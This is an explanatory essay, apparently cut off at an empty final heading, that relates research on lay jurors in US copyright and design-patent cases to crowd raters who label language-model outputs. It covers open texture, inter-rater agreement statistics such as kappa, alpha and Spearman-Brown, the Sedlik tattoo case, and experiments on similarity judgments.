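# Lay judges of similarity, originality and harm: what jury research implies for crowd labels

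## Concepts without sharp rules, and how agreement between judges is measured

Lay judges are people asked to decide or rate a matter in which they have no special training. Jurors are the oldest example. In a US copyright trial, a juror may have to decide whether one song is "substantially similar" to an earlier one, meaning that it takes enough protected expression to infringe. Companies that build language models also pay lay judges, called raters or annotators, to read two answers a model wrote to the same request and mark the better one, or to read a single answer and mark it harmful or harmless.

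Neither the juror nor the rater gets a rule that settles every case. The juror has a legal phrase and the judge's instructions, and the rater has a set of guidelines. Both must apply an ordinary-sounding concept to cases that the people who wrote the phrase or guidelines may never have considered, and conscientious people who do this often disagree. Researchers studied jurors long before anyone paid crowds to label the output of language models. How much of that research applies to raters depends partly on the purpose of a lay judge and partly on what it means for two lay judges to agree.

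The raters' choices matter because developers train models on them, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the philosopher Coyne (2026) divides the method into four steps. People rank alternative outputs of a model. If several people ranked the same outputs, the developers combine their rankings, for instance by majority vote. They then use the results to train a second model, the reward model, which can score any output, including those no person has read. Finally, they adjust the language model so that it tends to produce outputs the reward model scores highly. Some related methods skip the reward model and train on the rankings directly. In a newer variant, another language model does the ranking, sometimes by applying a written list of principles. Human feedback is useful because people can recognise a helpful or offensive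 answer far more easily than anyone can write down what makes it so.

### Open texture

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" in 1945. In one of his examples, someone sees what looks like a cat next door, strokes it and hears it purr. Later the creature grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. The way people have used the word "cat" so far doesn't settle whether the creature was one. In *Open Texture and Analyticity*, Shapiro and Roberts (2019) say a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the facts about the object determine whether the word applies. Waismann thought this was true of most words for things in the world. He included even "gold", since a metal might one day pass every chemical test for gold and yet give off a new sort of radiation.

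Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but anyone who needs a sharp line can draw one, say at 1.835 metres. Nobody can remove open texture this way, because nobody knows in advance what kind of case will raise doubt. Shapiro and Roberts borrow an example from Simon Blackburn's dictionary of philosophy. "Mother" gave little trouble while the woman who produced the egg, the woman who carried the child and the woman who reared it were normally the same person. Medicine then made it possible for the first two to be different women, and the existing meaning of the word didn't settle which of them was the mother. Speakers can respond by deciding the new case, by letting the word take on two senses, or by coining new terms such as "gestational mother".

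"Original", "similar" and "harmful" are vague in the way "tall" is, and a cut-off would help a little, but it would not settle every new case. People settled how to use "a harmful remark" when every remark came from a person. A chatbot's answer removes that assumption, much as surrogacy removed the one behind "mother". Waismann applied "open texture" to descriptive concepts, whereas calling something "harmful" also judges it. Lawyers use the phrase more loosely, for any concept that has clear cases but no rule to settle every new one, and this looser sense fits the questions put to jurors and raters.

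The lawyers' standard example comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who in 1958 imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers automobiles, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart concluded that a general word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases. According to Schauer's *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008), Hart aimed the example at the American legal realists, who he thought had focused on difficult appeals for so long that they saw all law as equally uncertain. He wanted to point out that most applications of most rules are easy.

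In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Lon Fuller (1958) argued instead that even the easy cases are easy because we see at once what the rule is for. A noisy car has to stay out of the park whether the rule protects quiet or people out for a stroll. Fuller asked what Hart would do if local patriots wanted to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule bars it. In another of his examples, a statute makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station. One man dozes upright at three in the morning while he waits for a late train. Another has settled down with a blanket and pillow, but a policeman arrests him before he falls asleep. Only the first man has slept, but Fuller doubted that a judge who fined the second would be unfaithful to the law.

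Hart returned to the subject in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Its chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* argues that law itself depends on lay judgment, because general rules can work only if very many people share the capacity to recognise particular acts and things as instances of a general class. Experiments can test how far people share this capacity and what they rely on when they use it.

Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, asked 272 volunteers whether various customers had broken a restaurant's rule against dogs. The owner had introduced the rule after a dog ran about, jumped and barked, and its stated aim was to spare the other customers a nuisance. One customer brought a badly behaved dog, another a dog so quiet in its bag that people took it for a toy, another a stuffed dead dog, and another a dog in a very realistic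 pig costume. Both the wording of the rule and its purpose affected the answers, there and in three further studies, but the wording counted for more. The balance also shifted with the way people made the judgment. The customer's blameworthiness influenced spontaneous answers, but that influence disappeared when the set-up encouraged analysis. The first group of volunteers was young and came through social media, so the exact weights may not hold for a jury pool. Still, the pattern means that two people can understand a rule perfectly well and disagree about a case because they give its text and purpose different weight.

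*Comparative judgement for experimental philosophy* tested Hart's park example using a format familiar to AI raters, a choice between two items. Some participants chose the better example of a vehicle, some the worse violation of a "no vehicles in the park" sign, and some the bigger nuisance in a park. Judgments about violations again drew on both the meaning of the words and the intention behind them. Paired choices have an advantage in the penumbra because they can rank doubtful items, where a yes-or-no question would only divide participants. They also make it clear that "worse violation" and "better example" are separate questions, which is easy to forget when a single label such as "harmful" covers both.

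### Measuring instrument or standard

Suppose ten raters read a model's answer about a medicine, and seven say the dose it gives is correct. Whether the dose is correct is a matter of fact, so the raters are serving as measuring instruments, and their disagreement shows that some of them are wrong. Now suppose the same ten people read two jokes and seven prefer the first. Nobody has made a mistake. If the developer wants to know which joke people find funnier, the standard is people's reactions, and the raters' reactions are a sample of it.

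Most questions in copyright and AI labelling fall somewhere between matters of fact, such as the correct dose of a drug, and matters of taste, such as whether a joke is funny. US courts judge substantial similarity from the standpoint of an "ordinary observer", a hypothetical lay member of the audience, so the juror comes close to being the standard. "Harmful" can mean that an answer is likely to injure someone, which is a prediction and can be false, or that the community finds the answer unacceptable, which depends on what its members think.

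Whether disagreement counts as error depends on the panel's role. If the panel is an instrument for finding a right answer, a 7–3 split is noise, and it makes sense to keep only the majority view. If the panel is the standard, the split is itself the result, and a dataset that records only "first joke better" omits it. Such a panel can still misrepresent the public, even when each member reports a reaction correctly, if it is too small or the company recruited everyone from one place. The company would have to fix this through recruitment, because better guidelines would not make the panel more representative.

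Coyne classifies raters' roles a little differently, by asking why a developer should pay attention to what raters say. Raters may be extending the developer's own judgment to cases the developer has no time for, and the developer can then overrule them at will. They may be giving evidence, either about facts or about what the community thinks. Or they may have some authority to decide, as a representative group to which the developer has handed the decision. It makes sense to look for high agreement when raters stand in for the developer or give evidence about facts. When they give evidence about a community's divided preferences, or exercise authority on its behalf, Coyne regards agreement as the wrong test, since there was no reason to expect it. Juries are hard to place in this scheme. The philosopher David Estlund, whom Coyne cites, holds that we have reason to respect a verdict both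 because juries tend to reach the truth and because the court picks jurors at random.

Raters also need to know which question they are answering. They could be judging which answer best fits company policy, whether most people would find an answer offensive, or whether the system should be able to give it. If they are asked only whether an answer is harmful, they have to choose among these questions themselves. Coyne suspects that part of the low agreement in published datasets comes from raters answering different questions, which is a plausible conjecture.

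### Percent agreement and chance

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two judges give the same answer, but it has a well-known defect. For example, two raters read the same 100 model outputs, and each flags 10 as harmful, with 5 flagged by both.

| | Rater B flags | Rater B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A flags** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Rater A does not flag** | 5 | 85 | 90 |
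| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 5 + 85 = 90 outputs, so percent agreement is 90%, but most of that agreement is on harmless outputs that hardly anyone would flag. Two raters who each flagged 10 outputs at random would also agree most of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual calculation of this chance agreement, which multiplies the share of items that one rater put in each category by the share that the other put there, then adds the products. Here that is 0.10 × 0.10 for "harmful" plus 0.90 × 0.90 for "harmless", or 82% agreement by chance.

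Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, expresses how far two judges got beyond that point as a share of how far they could have got:

**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

In the example, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means that the judges agree less than they would by chance. Kappa is closer to what a developer would want to know than the raw agreement of 0.90, because both raters flagged only 5 of the 15 outputs that at least one of them flagged.

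Whether 0.44 is good depends partly on convention. It is "moderate" on the scale of Landis and Koch, used in *Diagnostic Performances of an Occupational Burnout Detection Method Designed for Healthcare Professionals*, and "weak" on McHugh's scale, used in *Observational Review and Analysis of Concussion* for video of rugby injuries. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the acceptable range above 0.6. Guitton and colleagues (2024) found a higher average kappa, 0.7, when annotators marked the open-textured words in legal texts. So people can agree rather well on where a text leaves room for dispute, but this doesn't show that they would agree on how to settle it.

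Kappa is also flawed because it can change with how common a label is, even when raters disagree on the same number of outputs. If harmful outputs had been common, so that each rater flagged 50 and they shared 45 flags, percent agreement would still be 90%, but chance agreement would be only 50% and kappa would be 0.80 instead of 0.44. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these statistics for language researchers, calls the low values that kappa can give despite high observed agreement the "kappa paradox", and lists alternatives that treat chance differently. Bennett's S assumes that a guessing rater picks every label equally often, and it gives 0.80 for the original table. Gwet's AC1, which statisticians designed for lopsided data, gives about 0.88. Because the same table can yield 0.44, 0.80 or 0.88, a reader cannot tell much from a kappa reported without the underlying answer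 rates.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

**alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)**

Researchers like alpha because it can handle any number of raters, items that some raters skipped, and scales as well as categories. On a scale, it can treat 6 versus 7 as a smaller disagreement than 1 versus 7. When two raters label every item, alpha is very nearly equivalent to Cohen's kappa, though James describes them as equivalent. Alpha differs because it pools the two raters' answer rates and adjusts for sample size. In the worked example, alpha is 0.447 and kappa is 0.444.

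The intraclass correlation is the usual measure of agreement for numerical ratings, such as originality on a scale from 1 to 7. Ratings vary because the items differ, some raters are harsher than others, and people are inconsistent. The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between the items. One common version measures absolute agreement, so it is lower when one rater always scores two points below another. Another version measures only consistency and ignores that gap. An ordinary correlation also ignores the gap, so two raters' scores can correlate perfectly even if they never give the same number.

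### From one rater to a panel

Courts rarely rely on one juror, and developers often average several ratings. An average is steadier than the scores that go into it, and the Spearman-Brown formula, which dates from 1910, gives the size of the gain. If *r* is the reliability of a single rater, measured by the intraclass correlation, then the reliability of the average of *k* raters is:

**panel reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)**

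If a single rater's reliability is 0.30, then 30% of the variation in that person's ratings comes from differences between the items and 70% is individual error. Averaging across raters leaves the 0.30 unchanged, since every rater is looking at the same items. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and with twelve raters the 0.70 shrinks to a twelfth of its size, about 0.058. The reliability of the average is then 0.30 / 0.358, or about 0.84. The formula gives the same result: 12 × 0.30 / (1 + 11 × 0.30) = 3.6 / 4.3. Twelve individually unreliable raters can therefore produce a fairly reliable average, and reaching 0.90 takes twenty-one raters.

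The prediction holds up well in practice. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, examined a widely used dataset in which 13 people rated 353 pairs of words for similarity of meaning. The reliability of one rater was 0.59, and that of the 13-person average was 0.95. They then collected the ratings twice more from paid online workers, 13 per pair each time, and compared the two new sets of averages. Agreement between the sets rose from 0.57 with one rater per pair to 0.94 with thirteen, and the Spearman-Brown formula tracked the whole increase using only two ratings per pair. They recommend reporting both figures, because the single-rater figure describes the labelling process and the panel figure describes the data that people use.

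The formula does not fully fit juries. It covers averages of numerical scores, and Wong and Paritosh knew of no equivalent for majority votes on yes-or-no questions. It also assumes that judges' errors are independent, but jurors who deliberate hear the same arguments and influence one another. The 0.84 therefore describes twelve people who, unlike jurors, write down their scores privately.

Averaging does not remove an error that all the raters share, and such an error raises measured reliability. Suppose raters judging the quality of a model's answers all favour longer ones, whether or not they are better. Of the variation in one rater's scores, let 0.20 reflect real quality, 0.10 length, and 0.70 individual error. Because every rater responds to length in the same way, the 0.10 counts as a difference between items, so single-rater reliability is again 0.30 and a panel of twelve again reaches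 0.84. But if length is unrelated to quality, the panel's average correlates with real quality at only about 0.75. Adding more raters moves reliability towards 1 but cannot raise that correlation above 0.82.

Reliability is how far repeated or parallel judgments give the same result, while validity is how far they track the property they are supposed to measure. High agreement does not establish validity. A guideline that told raters to flag every answer containing a swear word would produce almost perfect agreement but measure harm poorly. James mentions more realistic ways this can happen. Tight deadlines can push raters towards the same superficial cues, and experts with similar backgrounds can agree because they share a blind spot. Low agreement is just as hard to interpret, since it may come from careless work or from items on which thoughtful people differ. Inferring accuracy from agreement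 requires extra assumptions, chiefly about how independent the judges' mistakes are.

James advises publishing ambiguous cases and comparisons with some outside reference alongside the agreement figures. The choice of reference depends on the raters' job. If their job is to measure quality, their taste for length is a bias, and an independent test of the answers could expose it. If the developer wants to know what the public prefers, and the public does prefer long answers, the same 0.10 belongs in the measurement, and the developer would check whether the raters resemble the public.

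## The ordinary observer test in copyright courts

US copyright law also has an old dispute over whether the public's taste is a bias or part of what a panel should measure. Copyright protects an author's expression of an idea, but anyone may use the idea itself. A playwright may write about two feuding families whose children marry, but may not copy the scenes and dialogue of someone else's play on that theme. Most disputes fall between those extremes, and Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1930 that nobody had ever been able to fix the boundary between idea and expression, or ever would.

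Neither Congress nor the Supreme Court has set a detailed test for when a copy takes too much expression, so the federal appeals courts, each covering a region called a circuit, developed their own. In *An Empirical Study of Copyright's Substantial Similarity Test*, Asay (2022) examined a random sample of 1,005 opinions from 1978 to 2020 and found that the Second Circuit, which includes New York, and the Ninth, which includes California, dominate the field.

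### Arnstein v. Porter

The Second Circuit set out the classic test in 1946, after the songwriter Ira Arnstein accused Cole Porter of plagiarising his songs. The trial judge had thrown the case out before trial, but the appeals court sent it to a jury and separated two questions for it to decide.

The first question was whether Porter had copied Arnstein's songs. Arnstein could try to prove this by showing that Porter had access to his songs and that the songs were alike in ways coincidence would not explain. Experts could testify on this question and analyze the music note by note. If the jurors found copying, they had to decide whether it amounted to "unlawful appropriation", meaning that Porter had taken too much. The answer depended on how the songs sounded to ordinary listeners, and expert analysis could not settle it.

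Judge Jerome Frank gave an economic reason for the division. In his view, the law protects a composer's prospective income from a popular song, which depends on whether the lay public likes the song. The jury should therefore ask whether the defendant took so much of what pleases lay listeners that he took something belonging to the plaintiff. By this test, a musicologist who detected a borrowing that no ordinary listener could hear would have proved copying but no legal wrong. Jurors' reactions therefore come close to defining whether Porter took too much, whereas whether he copied is a fact they can get wrong.

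Arnstein lost before the jury and appealed again, this time without a lawyer. In its second opinion in *Arnstein v. Porter* (1946), a single short paragraph, the Second Circuit found that the evidence of copying had been open to dispute, so it only had to check whether the trial judge had put the questions to the jury fairly.

Judges have not kept to Frank's division of labour. Asay found that they usually decide whether the defendant copied a work by asking whether the defendant had access to it, and rarely consider expert evidence on that question. They use experts more often on appropriation, where Arnstein gave experts the smaller role. Asay studied judges' written opinions, so these results don't describe how juries decide.

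### The extrinsic and intrinsic tests

Judge Anthony Johnstone's concurrence in *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* (2026), a Ninth Circuit case about a tattoo, traces that court's version of the test to *Roth Greeting Cards v. United Card* (1970). In *Roth*, the defendant's greeting cards closely resembled the plaintiff's in their characters, wording, lettering and layout. The trial court found no infringement because most of the shared elements were too ordinary to protect. The appeals court agreed about the separate elements but held that the combination was original, and that the two sets of cards were the same "in total concept and feel".

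The court built this phrase into a two-part test in *Krofft v. McDonald's* (1977). The makers of the children's series *H.R. Pufnstuf* had sued over McDonald's commercials featuring the character Mayor McCheese. Under the "extrinsic" test, the court compared the ideas in the two works on criteria it could list and analyse, such as subject matter and setting, and could use expert testimony. If the ideas matched, the jury applied the "intrinsic" test, comparing the expression of those ideas as an ordinary reasonable person would respond to it, without experts or a breakdown of the works into parts. The characters differed in clothing, colours and mannerisms, but the court upheld the jury's finding of infringement because the commercials had captured the show's total concept and feel.

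Over the next decade, judges added more elements to the extrinsic test, including theme and mood. By *Shaw v. Lindheim* (1990), it covered nearly everything concrete about a work's expression. The court accepted the change and described the two tests as objective and subjective. This left the jury's test with very little content, and the court called it "virtually devoid of analysis".

| Case | Analytic question | Lay question |
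|---|---|---|
| *Arnstein* (1946) | Did the defendant copy? | Did the defendant take too much of what pleases lay listeners? |
| *Krofft* (1977) | Are the ideas similar? | Is the expression similar? |
| *Shaw* (1990) | Is the expression objectively similar? | Is the expression subjectively similar? |

A plaintiff has to pass both tests, as an enlarged panel of the Ninth Circuit confirmed in *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020), a dispute over "Stairway to Heaven". Judges can decide the extrinsic test before trial but leave the intrinsic test to the jury.

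Jurors get little help applying the ordinary observer test. The Ninth Circuit's *17.19 Substantial Similarity*, an entry in its manual of model jury instructions, contains a comment on the case law but no wording for a judge to read out. According to the comment, the Ninth Circuit requires trial judges to tell jurors which elements copyright does not protect, whether the works must be "substantially similar" or "virtually identical", and that they may consider the work as a whole. These instructions do not specify how much similarity is substantial.

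### The Miles Davis tattoo

In 1989 Jeffrey Sedlik photographed the jazz trumpeter Miles Davis, dimly lit against a black background, with his fingers over his lips in a "Shh!" gesture. Sedlik had arranged the fingers to suggest musical notes, adjusted Davis's hair, and chosen the clothes, lighting and camera position. In 2017 the tattoo artist Katherine Von Drachenberg, better known as Kat Von D, offered a friend a free tattoo of Davis, and the friend sent her the photograph as a reference. She traced the photograph to make a sketch and a stencil, then inked the portrait on his arm, mostly in freehand shading. Her shop advertised the tattoo online as "100% exactly the same as the reference".

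Sedlik sued, and the case went to trial in January 2024. Von Drachenberg admitted that the main features were very similar but pointed out that she had added shading and texture to the face, altered the hair to give a sense of movement, and left out the black background, some of the clothing and Sedlik's reflection in Davis's eyes. The jurors examined the tattoo on the friend's arm. The judge had told them that copyright protects only the particular expression of an idea, not concepts. They heard one sentence on the intrinsic test, which described it as a holistic comparison of the works' total concept and feel.

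The jury found that the tattoo, the sketch and four social media posts were not substantially similar to the photograph. Four other posts showed the photograph itself beside Von Drachenberg as she worked. She conceded that those were similar, but the jury excused them as fair use, a defence that permits some copying.

Juries don't explain their verdicts, and this one could have several explanations. The jurors may have thought that the tattoo reproduced only Davis's face and pose, which Sedlik did not own in isolation. They may have felt that a picture on skin is different in kind from a photographic print, or they may have given a lot of weight to the missing background. The trial judge upheld the verdict by inferring that the jury had found that only unprotected elements were copied, which is possible, but nothing in the verdict confirms it.

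On 2 January 2026, three judges of the Ninth Circuit affirmed. They held that they could not replace the jury's impression with their own. Failure on the intrinsic test was enough to defeat the claim, so they did not reach the extrinsic test. Two of the three, Johnstone and Kim McLane Wardlaw, wrote that the precedents they had applied were wrong. Both thought the tattoo infringed Sedlik's copyright. Wardlaw proposed dropping the intrinsic test and concentrating on separating protected from unprotected elements. Johnstone agreed, and argued that the intrinsic test had lost its original purpose of protecting an author's combination of elements as a whole.

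Chief Judge Murguia's order of 9 June in *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* (2026) granted a rehearing en banc, in which a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges reconsiders a panel's decision. The order also vacated the panel's opinion, which is therefore no longer precedent. The court rarely grants such rehearings and took only 15 cases that way in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tattoo Copyright Case Sparks Calls to Replace 'Similarity' Test* (2026). At the argument on 29 September, Sedlik's lawyer urged the judges to abolish the intrinsic test, according to Law360's *En Banc 9th Circ. Mulls Copyright Test Change In Tattoo Case*. The court had not ruled by early December 2026.

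### The case for the lay test

The Motion Picture Association's *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2026) defends the intrinsic test but sides with neither Sedlik nor Von Drachenberg. The association represents the large film studios, which appear in court both as copyright owners and as alleged infringers. It argues that artists make works for real audiences, who experience them whole. Someone who compares two works piece by piece may find a difference in every piece and still miss that the whole is the same, as could easily have happened with Pufnstuf and Mayor McCheese. The association accepts that the tattoo jury may have got it wrong, but adds that the jurors, unlike the appeals judges, saw the tattoo on a living arm.

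The argument about wholes is weaker than it was in 1977. As Johnstone's concurrence points out, courts now consider an author's selection and arrangement of elements under the extrinsic test, so they could drop the intrinsic test and still protect a combination. The association also cites *Pasillas v. McDonald's* (1991), about two Halloween masks of the man in the moon, one youthful and carefree, the other careworn and fatherly. The case is a good example of overall impression separating two versions of the same idea, but judges decided it without a trial, so it doesn't show that the comparison needs a jury.

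Frank's economic argument gives lay people a stronger claim to decide. If the public cannot hear what a song took from an earlier one, the borrowing is less likely to win listeners for the later song. Jurors come from the public and can report their own reactions, whereas a musicologist would have to guess at them.

The ordinary observer test works best when the jurors resemble the people who buy the work. In *Krofft* the audience was children, and the court stressed the works' effect on young people's minds. Adult jurors have to estimate children's reactions, and they can get them wrong.

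A photographer's income also depends on licences, which Sedlik had sold for other uses of the portrait. The friend chose the photograph partly because he liked its simplicity, and nobody paid Sedlik for the tattoo. Sedlik's loss is hard to estimate because the only tattoo licence he had ever issued was retroactive and free. The one sentence the jurors heard about the intrinsic test did not mention income or what made the photograph appealing. Two pictures can feel different even though the second has taken what made the first worth licensing, so Frank's reasoning supports asking lay people a question, but not quite the one these jurors got.

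Courts also consider market harm, under fair use. In a separate ruling on Von Drachenberg's posts, the panel thought they were unlikely to affect the photograph's market, according to *The Ninth Circuit Affirms Non-Infringement Verdict*, a summary by the law firm CLL.

### The case against it

In her concurrence, Wardlaw rejects Frank's starting point. She argues, drawing on the treatise *Nimmer on Copyright*, that copyright protects authors against the taking of their work, whether or not the public notices. A jury's sense that two works feel alike can be important evidence of infringement, but jurors may miss a likeness because a skilful copyist disguised what he took or because they lack the training to recognise it in another medium. Tattoo artists who filed a brief in the case said the change of medium explained every difference they saw between the tattoo and the photograph.

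Much of the dispute about experts follows from this disagreement. If the lay reaction is evidence of what the defendant took, expert help should make it more accurate. But if the reaction is itself the standard, an expert who teaches jurors to notice things they would have missed makes them less like the audience they represent.

Wardlaw's other main objection is that jurors may react to things copyright doesn't protect. The Copyright Act excludes concepts from protection, yet the judge asks jurors about "total concept". The "feel" of a work may come from elements nobody owns, such as Davis's face. Jurors can therefore err in either direction. Wardlaw cites an Eleventh Circuit opinion in which the judges imagined a copy that reproduces most of a work but leaves out the small part copyright protects. Even a properly instructed juror would find it hard to call that copy lawful, although it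 is. In the tattoo case, Johnstone suspected the opposite error, that small changes had distracted the jurors from extensive copying of protected expression.

Johnstone was more troubled that the courts can correct only one of these errors. When a jury wrongly finds infringement, the defendant can appeal under the extrinsic test, in which judges separate out the unprotected elements. The singer Katy Perry got a verdict over "Dark Horse" overturned this way in *Gray v. Hudson* (2022). A plaintiff has almost no recourse when a jury wrongly finds no similarity, and Johnstone noted that the Ninth Circuit had never reversed such a verdict under the intrinsic test.

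The same imbalance exists before trial. A defendant can win by persuading a judge that the works fail the extrinsic test. According to IP Update, other Ninth Circuit judges decided *Yonay v. Paramount Pictures*, a case about a *Top Gun* film, at that stage on the same day as the tattoo decision. A plaintiff must pass both tests, so nearly every plaintiff needs a jury. Johnstone found only one published exception, which involved almost identical works in the same medium.

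These procedural rules favour defendants, but it is less clear which side the wording of the test favours. The law professor Eric Goldman told Bloomberg Government that more plaintiffs would probably lose under a new test, because jurors could no longer give them credit for shared concepts. Johnstone's claim can also be true, since it is about who gets a second chance rather than what jurors may count.

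Johnstone also argued that the test is unpredictable and that different juries could reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence. The tattoo trial cannot establish this, because it had only one jury. Researchers can look for such disagreement by showing the same pair of works to many people, as they have done with images and songs.

### Proposed replacements

The Motion Picture Association would have jurors compare the works' overall "artistic effect" or "artistic impression". This wording would remove the conflict with the statute over "concept", but it would do little to reduce the vagueness of "feel", because jurors would have no more guidance on how much artistic effect two works must share.

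Sedlik wants a single objective test. The *Law, disrupted* podcast episode *Major Change in Copyright Law?* describes a related proposal in which the judge would decide before trial which elements copyright protects, and the jury would decide only whether the defendant had materially copied them. This usefully separates a legal question from a comparison that lay people can make. If the tattoo jury had received a list of what Sedlik owned in the photograph, an appeals court could have checked the list without knowing the jurors' reasons. But the judge would need to define the protected combination carefully, or the list could break up the whole that the court in *Roth* wanted to protect.

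The lawyer Mark Lezama, speaking to Bloomberg, suggested the Second Circuit's method, which filters out unprotected elements before comparing the rest. But the Second Circuit also considers "total concept and feel", as the association points out, so adopting its whole approach would not remove that phrase. Goldman expected difficult borderline cases to remain under any wording. That seems right for a concept without sharp boundaries, but a clearer test could still help with other cases, and both concurring judges thought the tattoo case was not borderline.

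### Ordinary observers of patented designs

Courts also use an ordinary observer for design patents, which protect the ornamental appearance of manufactured goods. In *Gorham v. White* (1871), the Supreme Court held that a design infringes if it looks so much like the patented one that an ordinary observer, giving the attention a buyer usually gives, would buy one thinking it was the other. The justices worried that experts would notice small differences that buyers miss, so an imitator could escape by changing details. Wardlaw had the opposite worry about the tattoo, that untrained people would miss similarities. The design question is more definite than a question about total concept and feel, because answering it means predicting what buyers would do.

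Critics of design-patent law complain that juries have too little to decide. The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals nationwide, wrote in *Egyptian Goddess v. Swisa* (2008) that some designs are "sufficiently distinct" that a court can see no infringement without further analysis. In *Range of Motion v. Armaid*, a case about two hand-held massage devices, the trial judge acknowledged that the devices looked quite similar "at a conceptual level", but went through their differences and contrasted the "stylized" impression of one with the "robust and workman like" impression of the other. He ruled for the defendant without a jury, and an appeals panel affirmed.

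On 11 August, the full Federal Circuit voted 7–4 not to rehear *Range of Motion Products, LLC v. Armaid Company Inc* (2026). *Attys Looking To Justices To Resolve Design Patent 'Mess'* (Davis, 2026) reports that lawyers now hope the Supreme Court will step in. Judge Tiffany Cunningham, who voted with the majority, argued that jurors cannot judge infringement until a judge has told them what the patent covers, including which features are ornamental and which are merely functional. She also noted that the trial judge had compared both devices with earlier designs and reached the same result.

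Chief Judge Kimberly Moore replied in dissent that a design patent consists of pictures, which judges are no better than jurors at comparing. She argued that deciding which features are functional requires evidence about how people use the product, which juries routinely weigh. Her objection also matters for copyright, because if judges took over separating protected from unprotected elements, they might settle much of the dispute before the jury compared the works.

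Moore also objected to the shortcut's wording. The Supreme Court asked whether two designs are substantially the same, but judges who use the shortcut ask whether they are "plainly dissimilar". She cited research suggesting that this change in wording biases people's judgments of infringement.

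## Image pairs: what raters are told changes how similar works look

By the time a jury compares two works, it has usually heard how the plaintiff made the original, how the defendant came across it and perhaps how the copy affected sales. Jurors who follow the order of questions in *Arnstein* have also just decided that the defendant copied. The judge then expects them to ignore all of this and compare only the works. In *Judging Similarity*, Balganesh, Manta and Wilkinson-Ryan (2014) tested whether people can do this, using participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks where researchers also buy labels for AI datasets.

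### Copied or made independently

In the first experiment, 152 people rated eight pairs of images from 1 (least similar) to 7 (most similar). The researchers picked pairs with a mix of similarities and differences, because near-identical or unrelated works seldom reach trial. They told everyone to base their answers "entirely on a comparison of the works themselves". Some participants, chosen at random, then read that the maker of the later image had copied the earlier one. The rest read that the maker had not known about the earlier image.

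The mean rating was 4.61 among people who thought the image was a copy and 4.28 among those who thought it was independent, a significant difference (p = 0.009). The gap varied a lot between pairs. A pair labelled "American Gothic" got nearly the same rating from both groups. Two pairs of rugs had gaps of 0.57 and 0.69, the only ones that were significant on their own. Those two pairs account for nearly half of the total gap, and without them the average falls to about 0.23 and the evidence for a difference becomes marginal (p = 0.068). Still, seven of the eight pairs differed in the same direction.

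Ratings depended more on the image pair than on what raters were told about it. Among people who believed the later image was created independently, average ratings ranged from 3.51 for one pair to 4.84 for another, a difference four times as large as the effect of the word "copied". The experiment had no group that heard nothing about the later image's origin, so "copied" may have raised the ratings, "did not know" may have lowered them, or both. Readers of the published article can't easily judge the pairs for themselves because the law review, worried about copyright liability, refused to print all the images.

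### Effort and lost sales

The second experiment came closer to a trial. Each of 493 people rated a single pair of photographs from 1 to 10, after reading that one was a copy of the other and that a finding of substantial similarity could make the copier liable. Of these, 352 also read either that the original photographer had spent two months designing and setting up the shot or that it had taken ten minutes. The other 141 read either that sales of the original had fallen by over 60% since the copy appeared or that sales had not changed.

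| Similarity rating | Ten minutes' work | Two months' work |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.71 | 7.21 |
| Share rating 1–5 | 25.9% | 17.4% |
| Share rating 9–10 | 20.1% | 28.7% |

Telling raters about effort raised the mean similarity rating by half a point (p = 0.03), while telling them about lost sales made no detectable difference. Balganesh and colleagues examined the early data, saw no effect from lost sales, and assigned the remaining participants to the effort comparison. Adding people after looking at the data makes a chance finding more likely, so the p-value is probably too favourable. The sales comparison had only 141 people, which, judging by the spread of the effort ratings, is too few to detect a half-point effect most of the time.

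If the pattern is real, it is a problem for Judge Frank's economic defence of the lay test, since these lay judges responded to the photographer's labour and ignored the lost income. Tushnet (2014), in the Jotwell review *Seeing Like a Copyright Lawyer*, interprets the lack of a lost-sales effect as a moral intuition that matches fair use law. In her view, people see nothing wrong with offering buyers another variation on a theme, even if the first seller loses business, as long as the copying is otherwise acceptable.

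### Attention or moral motive

Balganesh and colleagues offer two explanations for the shifts. The first is that someone who is told an image is a copy expects similarities, looks for them and may miss the differences. The second is that people find copying unfair and lean, perhaps without noticing, towards the answer that would punish the copier.

The experiment with eight pairs cannot separate these explanations, because the word "copied" both directs attention and implies wrongdoing. But its participants read nothing about liability, so attention is the more likely cause there. In the experiment on effort, all participants knew that one photograph was a copy, so that knowledge can't explain why the ratings differed. Balganesh and colleagues therefore favour the moral explanation. Participants may have felt that two months of work gives a photographer stronger rights, or that free-riding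 on that much work is more shameful, and the data fit either possibility.

Learning about a photographer's effort might also raise viewers' similarity ratings without any moral feeling. Viewers who learn that a shot took two months may assume the pose and framing were deliberate, and give those features more weight when the copy shares them. One way to check would be to repeat the experiment without mentioning liability. If people were raising their ratings to punish the copier, the effect should shrink.

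### From a rating to a verdict

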